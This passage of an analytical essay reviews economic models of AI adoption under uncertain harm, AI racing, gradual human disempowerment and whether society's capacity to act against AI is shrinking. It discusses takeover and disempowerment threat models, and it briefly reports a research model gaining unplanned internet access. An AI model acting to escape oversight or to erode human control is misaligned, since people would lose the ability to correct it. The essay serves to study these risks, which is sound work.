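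The ability to act can decline unevenly, as figures for weeds in California show. According to the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO), eradication there was almost always possible for infestations of up to about one hectare. It succeeded in about 30 percent of cases between 1 and 100 hectares, and in about 25 percent between 100 and 1,000 hectares. Most of the drop in the chance of eradication therefore comes very early, so a manager whose infestation has already grown past about one hectare has less reason to rush than one whose infestation is still smaller.

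These rates can be used as estimates of surviving capacity. Suppose a manager has just found a small patch of an unfamiliar weed, with the same invented values of 100 for the loss and 5 for the cost. If eradication were certain to work later, the manager could wait for proof that the weed was harmful. If its chance of success will fall to 30 percent by then, the manager should remove the weed now if it has more than a 7 percent chance of becoming a serious pest. Below that, waiting is still better, as it will be for many new arrivals, since not all become pests.

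Managers can also influence how long the wait lasts. In *Managing exotic pests under uncertainty*, Saphores and Shogren (2005) consider a pest that managers cannot treat until they have studied its biology and the damage it does. The pest multiplies during the research, which takes an unknown amount of time, but spending more shortens the average. Managers should increase the research budget until another dollar reduces the expected cost of damage and treatment by exactly a dollar. In terms of the first model, they are paying to learn the truth while s is still high.

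## What do economic models say about adopting AI while its harms are uncertain?

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Economists have since built several models of how quickly society should adopt a technology that may later prove harmful. Their recommendations range from waiting decades to adopting at once, depending mostly on how society would discover the harm and whether it could then stop using the technology.

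### Adopting slowly while watching for a disaster

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, such as mass unemployment or disinformation that harms democracy. A disaster damages every sector using the new technology, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Some sectors can then return to the old technology, but others are stuck with the new one and its damage forever. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

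Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen. Let μ be the current probability that one is coming, and λ the rate at which it would arrive. As long as nothing happens, μ falls:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

In their numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 0.05, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The learning is passive because the news arrives at the same rate however many sectors have switched.

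A sector should use the new technology if this year's gain is larger than the expected loss from being caught with it:

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

Here N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. ρ is society's discount rate, η is the probability that the sector could not switch back, and δ is the yearly damage as a multiple of N. The full condition also includes a factor for how well the technology suits each sector, which is 1 in the example. The brackets contain everything a sector would lose if it could not switch back. It would give up the old technology's output in all future years and suffer damage greater than the new technology's output. A sector that delays adoption gives up N − O for now but can still avoid that loss, much as an undeveloped valley can still be preserved.

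### Why faster progress can mean slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman find that if a new technology's possible damage is large, then past some point, the faster it improves, the later society should adopt it. In their example, the discount rate ρ is 4 percent and the old technology grows by 2 percent a year. The damage in one sector would be three times output, and the two technologies are currently equally good. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, a sector trapped with it loses 193 times its current yearly output. If it grows by 3.8 percent, the loss is 1,050 times, because the damage grows almost as fast as society discounts it. Delay also matters less when growth is fast, since most of the benefits are far in the future.

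In the early years, faster growth has the reverse effect. The new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner, so the first sectors have a reason to switch earlier. The next table gives the solutions to the adoption condition for the full example, in which half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back and damage is spread evenly across sectors from one to five times output.

| Growth of the new technology | First sectors switch | Half have switched | All have switched |
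|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 percent a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8 percent a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

Acemoglu and Lensman put the two totals at about 40 years and almost 60. The faster technology spreads first, but after about 22 years it should be in fewer sectors than the slower one would be.

The result reverses if the damage in a sector would be smaller than the output of the new technology. Faster growth is then a reason for more adoption, although adoption should still be gradual.

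### How far to trust the 40 and 60 years

Acemoglu and Lensman published the first version of the model in July 2023. For the example's initial 20 percent, they took the median estimate of existential risk from a 2022 survey of AI experts, about 10 percent, and doubled it to allow for lesser disasters. The growth rates come from a 2023 forecast that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to annual growth in the United States.

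Later estimates of the risk vary too much to settle the initial probability. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) cites a newer survey with a median of 5 percent, and estimates of about 20 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and from Elon Musk. If the initial probability were 10 percent instead of 20, full adoption would take about 32 years with slower growth and 46 with faster growth.

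A more serious problem is that the model works only if the new technology grows more slowly than the discount rate of 4 percent. The top of the growth forecast's range would give growth of 5.6 percent, a rate at which the model gives no answer. Rapid progress in AI since 2023 makes the upper part of that range harder to dismiss, although such progress does not translate directly into economic growth.

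The time scale has also shortened. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months. If a disaster would become apparent after five years on average instead of 20, the Acemoglu-Lensman condition gives full adoption after about 21 or 25 years. In the original example, no sector should switch for at least nine years, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The model is therefore more useful for showing what the pace of adoption should depend on than for setting a date.

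### Why firms adopt too early

A firm that ignores some of the harm it causes will switch too soon. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of firms that count only the square root of the damage multiple, so damage of four times output counts as two times. Full adoption then comes after about 30 years instead of 43 with slower growth, and about 40 instead of 59 with faster growth. Firms can also adopt AI for different uses in the wrong order, because the most harmful uses may be among the most profitable. AI-generated disinformation, for example, might be disastrous for democracy but good for a social media company.

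Firms have their own reasons to wait. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a company that deploys AI today commits itself to a particular design and may capture only part of later improvements. This gives the company a reason to avoid buying too early, but no reason to consider harm to anyone else.

Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector for the harm its firms ignore. Where that is impractical, a government could ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer safety record. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that such taxes cannot produce the best outcome when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what they expect. They propose that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a restricted trial, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw the product.

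### When people discover harms only by using AI

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) replaces passive learning with active learning in a two-period model. Each unit of AI adoption brings a benefit b and, with probability μ, a larger damage d. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals x₁, the share of the economy that has adopted it, so nothing is learned without adoption and full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful.

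If society can abandon AI later, it should adopt it everywhere at once as long as

μ ≤ (1 + β)b/(d + βb),

where β is the value of a benefit in the second period relative to the same benefit today. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs give a plus sign.) Suppose b is 1, d is 3 and β is 0.9. A society that could not learn would adopt AI only if the probability of harm were below 33 percent. One that learns by using it should adopt it at anything up to 49 percent, accepting an expected loss at first in order to find out.

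The advice changes if adoption is permanent. The next table uses the same figures to show how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period. The last column assumes passive learning, with a 50% chance that laboratory research reveals any harm.

| Probability that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Laboratory learning, irreversible |
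|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | All | All | All | All |
| 30 percent | All | All | 59 percent | None |
| 35 percent | None | All | 46 percent | None |
| 45 percent | None | All | None | None |

If the probability of harm is 30 percent, Gans's society and one that learns in the laboratory both have reason to hold back, because they might be stuck with a harmful technology. But Gans's society learns only by adopting AI, so it should still adopt it in more than half of the economy. At 35 percent, the prospect of learning leads it to adopt some AI when it would otherwise adopt none.

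These results therefore weaken the case for delay but do not remove it. They also concern limited harms. Gans considers job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and treats catastrophic risk as a separate concern about more advanced AI. A society that discovers the harm after one period has suffered damage of at most d, and survives to use what it has learned.

Gans points out that laboratory tests may miss effects that depend on how people respond to AI. A test might show that AI makes students easier to demotivate, but not how schools and students would adapt over several years. Testing one system at a time would also reveal little about a gradual loss of human influence, which would come from many uses of AI acting together. That loss might also be hard to undo, so the fourth column of the table is the closest match. Even that column may overstate how well trials detect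 harm, because it is based on a 50 percent chance of discovering the harm when half of the economy adopts AI. If people lose influence only once AI has replaced most of them, a trial on that scale could look harmless.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) assumes that people learn about a technology both by expanding its use and by waiting, and that they cannot reverse the expansion. The firm in charge knows at least as much as the regulator, and it may ignore harm to others or keep an outsized share of the gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator can get the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology may expand at each date and adjusting the cap as information arrives. In their model, this is also the only policy achieving that result that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. A firm that expands more slowly than the cap allows does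 no harm by doing so, because it keeps open the possibility of stopping if bad news comes.

### How a race can destroy the value of waiting

In the models so far, one decision-maker can set the pace, or at least restrain the firms. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks what happens when two rivals race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all the cognitive work that people do. Tan revised the paper in May 2026 and renamed it *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025). The revised version keeps the main argument but changes the liability rule.

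The first rival to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize worth V, of which the follower gets a share f. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The average payoffs are

leader: (1 − f)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: fπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a rival compares leading with following. It is better to lead whenever

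V > I/[(1 − 2f)π],

however large D is. But deploying has a positive average payoff for the leader only if

V > [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − f)π].

Tan calls the gap between the two values the "suicide region". As an invented example, suppose I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 1,000 and the winner takes the whole prize, so that f is zero. The rivals will race for any prize above 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile for the leader only if the prize is above 262.5. If the prize is 100, the leader's expected loss is 130 and the follower's is 200, so each rival would rather deploy at a loss than let the other deploy first. Doubling D widens the suicide region but doesn't change the incentive to race.

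In Pindyck's widget factory example, waiting is valuable because the firm can avoid a bad investment. In Tan's race, waiting protects nobody, since a mistake by the rival would do just as much harm. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not strike first can expect the peace to continue.

This conclusion assumes that the rival will deploy if the first side does not. Suppose instead that the rival might also hold back, leaving both with zero. In the example, waiting is then the better choice if the chance of this is above 35 percent, or above 17.5 percent if D is 2,000. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters when one side's restraint might lead the other to hold back too. Tan acknowledges that in a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation is stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first, but replies that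 the model describes the choice before a race begins, when cooperation is still possible.

Tan's thresholds also leave out much of real options theory. They compare payoffs at the moment of deployment without calculating the value of waiting for better safety research, which Tan leaves to future work.

### Limited disasters and liability

Tan argues that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not be enough to make governments slow down, although many people expect it to. The accident might convince both rivals that D is larger than they thought, but D does not affect whether they race. If each also believes its own system is safer than the other's, a higher D makes both more eager to win. In the example, a side that gives itself an 80 percent chance of success and its rival 70 percent gains an extra 100 from deploying first, and 200 if D doubles.

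This argument covers only what the rivals would do if the rules stayed the same. Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it were severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, which is what people who hope for one usually have in mind. A warning shot could also make a rival more likely to hold back, a possibility the model excludes by assumption.

Tan's main remedy is a liability that falls on the leader alone. The leader would post a large deposit before deployment and forfeit it for deploying a system without an independent safety certificate. If the liability is P, the leader prefers to deploy when

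V > [I + (1 − π)P]/[(1 − 2f)π].

In a winner-takes-all race, the liability P has to equal 2D for the rivals to wait as long as society would want, because society counts the loss to both of them. With the figures above, P would be 2,000 and the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 512.5. A liability of D would be enough to close the suicide region as Tan defines it, since it raises the threshold to 262.5. The first version of the paper had a formula that gave a required liability of zero in a winner-takes-all race, where the incentive to race is strongest, but the revision replaces that formula.

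Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit worth twice the cost of global ruin, and recommends liability mainly for smaller disasters, where even a partial deposit would help. The alternative is to share the prize, but in the example the follower would need to be guaranteed 49 percent of it. Both remedies also require an authority that can make the leader pay. A government could make a company pay, but it is less clear who could make the United States or China, the two rivals Tan mainly discusses, do so.

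### Delay with a deadline

Gan (a different economist from Gans) treats the race as a limit on how long a government can slow development. In this model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling and to delay progress by no more than 12 months, so that a foreign rival does not catch up. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

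The scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a research group, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed. Safety research would have to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous. Even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety, this would take at least 17 of the 30 available months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy would make it possible to keep both promises.

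Gan proposes doing the safety research first and then following the original development schedule. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to keep to that schedule, and can use the rest for safety research. At the lowest research productivity for which this plan works, it cuts the risk of catastrophe to 8 percent. Over five years, customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services, including all of the value from the first two years.

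In this model, slowing down without doing more safety research can increase the total risk. A pause stops the danger that comes from building more capable systems, but existing systems remain dangerous for as long as they are in use.

How much delay is worthwhile also depends on whose lives count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive now, most of whom will die of age or disease unless medicine improves dramatically. On that view, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and the best plan is often to develop superintelligence quickly and pause briefly before full deployment. According to an introductory note, the paper leaves out the aim of minimising existential risk. Someone who also counts future generations would have more reason to wait.

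### What the models leave out

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that everyone will recognise the disaster when it comes, so each year without one makes AI seem less likely to be dangerous. But a gradual loss of influence might never become obvious in this way. Suppose there is an even chance that society would fail to notice the disaster. After 40 years without an alarm, the probability that AI is dangerous would have fallen from 20 percent to about 12 percent, instead of 3 percent. A society that assumed it would notice any disaster would therefore adopt AI too quickly.

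More importantly, these models leave out the possibility that the regulator loses power. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the government can tax or ban the technology at any date. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their regulator would never want to abandon its cap, but they assume that it can always enforce one. In Gan's model, the deadline comes from a foreign rival, and the regulator's authority at home is secure. These models in effect fix surviving capacity, s in the previous section's model, at 1.

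Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, addresses this gap without a formal model. Callander agrees with Gans that people learn about a technology's effects on society mostly by using it. But use also makes the industry bigger, giving it more money and more voters who depend on it. By the time a government knows which rules it needs, the industry may be strong enough to block them. Callander cites as a warning the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

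A small change to Gans's model shows how this could matter. Suppose the chance that the government can still reverse adoption is 1 − x₁, so it falls from 1 if nobody adopts AI to 0 if everybody does. This relationship is only an illustration, because the true one is unknown. With the figures used earlier and a 30 percent probability of harm, 63 percent of the economy should adopt AI in the first period, compared with all of it if the government could always reverse adoption.

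If the probability of harm is 20 percent, 84 percent of the economy should adopt AI, compared with the whole economy at once if adoption is completely irreversible. A government with no power to reverse adoption has none to lose by allowing more of it. One that still has some power has an extra reason for restraint, because each further step makes it less likely that the government can undo the earlier ones.

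## Is society's ability to act against AI disempowerment shrinking?

The case for acting before society loses its capacity to act depends on whether that capacity is declining. Nobody has measured this for AI. Researchers have described several ways it could happen, and one has simulated how long it might take. Some events in 2026 suggest that the capacity is declining, and others suggest the opposite.

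### How people could lose their hold on the state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff their offices and fight their wars. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these needs have encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. They compare a government funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded largely by income such as oil revenue. Such a state can keep the loyalty of the army and the elite by sharing the money with them, and it has less reason to listen to taxpayers. This is a tendency with exceptions. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one.

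Governments also depend on police and soldiers, who can refuse orders and have families among the people they police. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints, and might let a government stop protests before they grew. If AI systems draft and interpret legislation, it may become too complex for people to use or challenge without AI. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on what the government does.

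Wealth is another route to political influence. Companies that profit from replacing workers have a reason to spend money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and favourable policies then make them richer. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing government policy and popular attitudes. The money available to AI companies is growing quickly. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

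Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy part of society to correct a failing one, as when a government regulates a market, can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone from a tax on AI companies. People would have an income, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Similarly, a government that protected people from harmful AI-made media would gain power over what they read and watch.

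These are reasons to expect a decline, but Kulveit and colleagues do not show that one has begun. They note that workers' share of US national income has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. By that measure, the American economy still depended heavily on people when their paper came out in January 2025. But the measure could miss an early loss of influence, because political power might move to AI companies before most workers lost their jobs.

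### Disempowerment spirals

*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes a more general pattern, the disempowerment spiral, in which a threat weakens the ability to respond to it. For example, a criminal organisation taking over a city frightens witnesses and bribes the police, which makes it easier to frighten and bribe more of them. This account is not independent of *Gradual Disempowerment*, because Raymond D is Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote both papers.

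The essay divides the ability to respond into three capacities, which match the steps of noticing a threat, agreeing on a response and carrying it out:

- Reasoning capacity declines when, for instance, infiltrators in an intelligence service tamper with its information.
- Coordination capacity declines when political polarisation destroys trust, so that people who see the problem cannot rally others.
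- Implementation capacity declines when an enemy bombs the factories that a country needs to defend itself.

The damage usually spreads beyond the original threat. HIV destroys the immune system, and patients then die of infections that a healthy body would have fought off. If AI weakened public debate, a society might handle a pandemic or a war less well, and either could further reduce its ability to deal with AI.

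According to *Disempowerment spirals*, people can pass the point of no return while they still have a lot of power, if containing the threat has come to require more than they have. Two of Kokotajlo's examples show how this could happen years before any visible takeover. In one, a developer has built a superhuman AI system and keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and rivals will soon release their own, with too little time left to persuade them not to. In the other, AI is good at persuasion but not very capable otherwise, and it has made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

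Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt concede that they have no "tight argument" that most existential risks would take this form. Their examples are cases in which a spiral occurred. Many threats have the opposite effect, as when the immune system defeats an infection and is better prepared for the next one. Judging how likely a spiral is would require counting both kinds of case, which nobody has done. The essay also allows that new tools could greatly increase people's capacity to respond, and some of those tools may be AI systems.

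### A simulation with dates

Sahoo (March 2026) gives a time scale for the decline in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. In the paper's scenario, governments rely on AGI to decide where money and attention should go. The systems highlight whatever causes the most outrage, so governments concentrate on visible crises. Experts in prevention leave or move to emergency work, and as officials understand less, they delegate more to the systems.

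Sahoo models this with the equation

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ × (1 − δDₜ − αUₜ).

Here C is people's capacity to challenge and change the decisions of AI systems, and D is the share of decisions they have delegated. U is 1 in a year when people don't use this capacity and 0 otherwise. Sahoo assumes that full delegation removes 8 percent of capacity a year (δ) and disuse another 9 percent (α). Once C falls below a threshold, rebuilding it is too expensive for any institution to attempt. Sahoo reports the following results.

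| Assumptions | Years until the loss is irreversible |
|---|---|
| Standard rates of decline, no remedies | 15 to 20 |
| Standard rates, with standard remedies | 25 to 35 |
| Standard rates, with protected budgets for prevention | 33 to 43 |
| Slow decline (δ of 3 percent, α of 2 percent) | 40 to 50 |
| Fast decline (both 15 percent) | 8 to 12 |

The standard remedies are formal channels for challenging AI decisions and rules that reserve some attention for important but less visible problems. Sahoo concludes that these only delay the loss of human control, and that preventing it would require a deeper redesign of institutions.

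The dates depend heavily on the threshold, which Sahoo doesn't quantify. If a government delegated everything and never used its own judgement, its capacity would fall by 17 percent a year. It would drop to half in less than four years and to 5 percent in about 16. With a threshold of one half, the point of no return would therefore come much sooner than the paper's 15 to 20 years.

The equation also contains nothing that could raise capacity, so as long as delegation continues, C keeps falling and eventually crosses any threshold, whatever the rates. Sahoo presents irreversibility under slow, standard and fast decline as a sign that the result is robust, but all three scenarios end that way because of the equation's form.

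Sahoo borrowed the rates from research on other subjects. The delegation rate draws on studies of Pentagon contractors, privatised prisons in Britain and companies that outsourced work. The disuse rate draws on research into memory, professional skills and organisations. Some of these sources fit badly. Sahoo cites an article titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* as evidence for a loss of 10 to 20 percent of cognitive skill a month. Even a source that fitted well would not show how quickly a government loses its judgement by relying on AGI, because no government has yet relied on it in the way Sahoo describes.

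The paper's only historical test uses the US federal budget. By Sahoo's classification, spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover after the financial crisis. Sahoo describes these sums as about 86 and 52 percent of all federal spending, which cannot be right, because the federal budget runs to trillions of dollars. The fall began long before governments could have delegated much to AI. The simulation only illustrates what would follow from its assumptions, so it is not evidence of whether capacity is declining now, or how fast.

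### Why people might fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers. These accounts describe many feedback loops, nearly all of which make the danger worse. Jedlička expects other loops to slow disempowerment, because people who lose work or independence to AI will blame it, organise, and demand protection, perhaps before AI reaches its full power.

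Workers have resisted threatening technology before. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers drew attention to their demands about AI by striking in 2023. Jedlička adds that many workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier groups did. Countries will also respond differently. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tighter control over both companies and public debate. Jedlička therefore considers a uniform worldwide loss of influence unlikely.

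Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect a dramatic advance in AI. A widely believed forecast of disempowerment could therefore lead people to prevent it.

This is a serious objection to any model in which capacity declines smoothly. But resistance does not always succeed, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Governments may suppress a revolt and emerge stronger. Workers and investors who depend on AI companies may form their own political bloc. Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and warns that past societies' success in correcting their mistakes does not guarantee future success. Differences between countries could also discourage them from limiting AI. Kulveit and colleagues fear that countries that do so to protect human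 influence will lose economic power to those that do not.

The critique gives no probabilities, so it does not show that capacity will last, but it does make a sudden rise or fall more plausible than Sahoo's steady decay. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales says that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and considers the case for expecting such powerful AI speculative.

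### What governments and companies did in 2026

The clearest recent example of the government's capacity to act came on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, a leading AI company, to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that the order applied inside and outside the United States, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company received the order that afternoon and had taken both models offline by night. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (AP, 2026) called the restrictions the government's most significant step so far to limit access to the most advanced models. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted them on June 30 after a Commerce Department review.

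Two weeks after that order, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. It added that it did not think this should become the normal process. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, attributes the limited release to pressure from the administration.

These cases show that a government can still stop or limit a powerful model quickly, at least when the developer is an American company that obeys. They were also favourable cases, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week and few people or businesses could have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a system that had run payrolls and hospitals for five years would be much harder. Gradual disempowerment might not involve any single product to withdraw.

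OpenAI also showed restraint. It reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It can now stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pause shows that a leading developer can interrupt its own work and restart it. But because OpenAI chose to pause, this is little evidence about whether anyone could make an unwilling company stop.

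Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the news site Transformer, found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local contests. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups that favour AI safety did well. It judged that strong legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. The industry's spending did not get it the results it wanted in this election, so the cryptocurrency industry's success in 2024, which Callander took as a warning, is not a reliable guide to what AI companies can achieve.

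### How quickly AI is moving

Over the same months, AI development seems to have sped up. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

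The public has seen little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put the most likely figure just below two and called a higher one plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

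Anthropic let outsiders study private data, interview about 15 employees and publish their main conclusions, and society knows more as a result. But society still needs a company's permission to learn how fast that company is moving.

The government has also kept information from the public. In early August, the Trump administration reportedly completed a framework for testing the most advanced models before release but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were still withholding it. Officials may be learning a great deal from these tests, but Congress, researchers and voters cannot judge whether the tests cover the right dangers or know what the government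 would do if a model failed.

### Absolute and relative capacity

A society can become better at responding to AI and still fall behind. Suppose a regulator needs 16 months to understand a major change in AI and write suitable rules, and such changes come every 20 months. Its rules are up to date for the last four months of each cycle. The regulator then hires more staff and cuts its response time to 12 months, but major changes start coming every 10 months. Its absolute capacity has grown, but its rules are now always out of date.

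Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call the difference between what AI can do and what people can control the "capability-control gap". They caution that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may leave a margin and there is no common scale for comparing the two. A slow regulator can also cope if its old rules cover the new development or if it can hold back a release until the regulator is ready. The events of June suggest that the US government can sometimes hold back releases, which makes its slowness at writing rules less dangerous.

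By this standard, the record of 2026 is mixed. Governments and companies took stronger action than before, so society's absolute capacity to act probably grew. Its relative capacity may have fallen, at least at the frontier, because any legislature would struggle to match a doubling in the speed of AI progress. But METR's estimate covers only how well one company's models perform on tasks with clear answers. People lose influence when organisations replace them with AI, which may happen more slowly than the models improve.

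### Will and ability

A government may fail to act because it is unable or unwilling to. The difference matters for timing because an election can restore the will to act within a few years, but voters cannot easily restore an ability the state has lost.

The US government's conduct in 2026 shows that it has considerable ability to act on AI, but that its willingness to do so is unpredictable. The administration had promised to leave AI alone, then intervened company by company without clear rules, which Axios' *AI+ Government* calls a "shadow AI policy". Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the June export control order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling concerns about Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the resulting system as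 arbitrary. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

The government's legal power to act is also narrower than the June order suggests. Ten days before that order, Trump signed an executive order that made government vetting of new models voluntary. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not have made vetting compulsory unless an existing law allowed it or Congress passed a new one, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt without such a law. Export controls let the administration act against Anthropic, but they would be of little use against an American company that replaced its managers with AI, or a state government that let AI decide who receives benefits.

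Will and ability also affect each other. Officials who never use a power may lose the staff and knowledge it requires, as Sahoo assumes. Using it arbitrarily can also do damage, if companies and voters come to see all AI regulation as political punishment and later resist a measure society needs. Low will today is therefore one reason to worry about ability later, even though the two are separate.

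### How someone could estimate surviving capacity

Surviving capacity, s, always refers to a particular response. A society might be very likely to keep the ability to withdraw a newly released model but much less likely to keep the ability to bring human officials back into an automated civil service.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have already lost. They would track AI's share of national income, separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. In politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation and the use of AI in lobbying, courts and security forces. Sahoo also suggests tracking how many times officials challenge an AI recommendation and how long experts in prevention stay in their jobs.

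Most of these indicators measure how exposed a society is, not whether it could still reverse course. A country might use AI throughout its government but still have well-trained officials who could take over within a week. Fewer challenges to AI decisions could mean that officials have given up or that the decisions have improved. Direct tests of the ability to respond would be more useful.

| Step | What to measure | What would suggest decline |
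|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Time between a company's discovery of a serious problem and the public's | The delay grows, or outside evaluators lose access |
| Agreeing | How often popular restrictions on AI pass when the industry opposes them | The success rate falls as AI companies grow richer |
| Carrying out | Time and cost of replacing an AI system with people or another system | Trial shutdowns take longer, or organisations stop attempting them |
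| Keeping pace | Response time divided by the time between major changes in AI | The ratio rises above 1 and stays there |

Some of this information does not yet exist. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks that voluntary reporting by AI companies has proven insufficient, and that the government still lacks mandatory incident reporting, a clear view of how companies use AI internally, and well-defined ways to respond. Without incident reports, nobody can calculate how many incidents went unnoticed.

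The best evidence would be a record of many attempts to restrict or withdraw AI systems, including how widely people were using each system at the time. Ecologists can estimate the chance of eradicating an invasive species because they have data on more than a hundred campaigns, including the size of each infestation. For US government action on frontier models, the only cases so far are the two from June 2026. Both succeeded, but if each attempt had only a 50% chance of success, both would still succeed a quarter of the time.

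A trial shutdown in a calm year, with a cooperative company, would give too high an estimate of s, because s matters only if the threat is real. By the time gradual disempowerment became serious, the company might be richer, officials less experienced and the public more dependent on the system.

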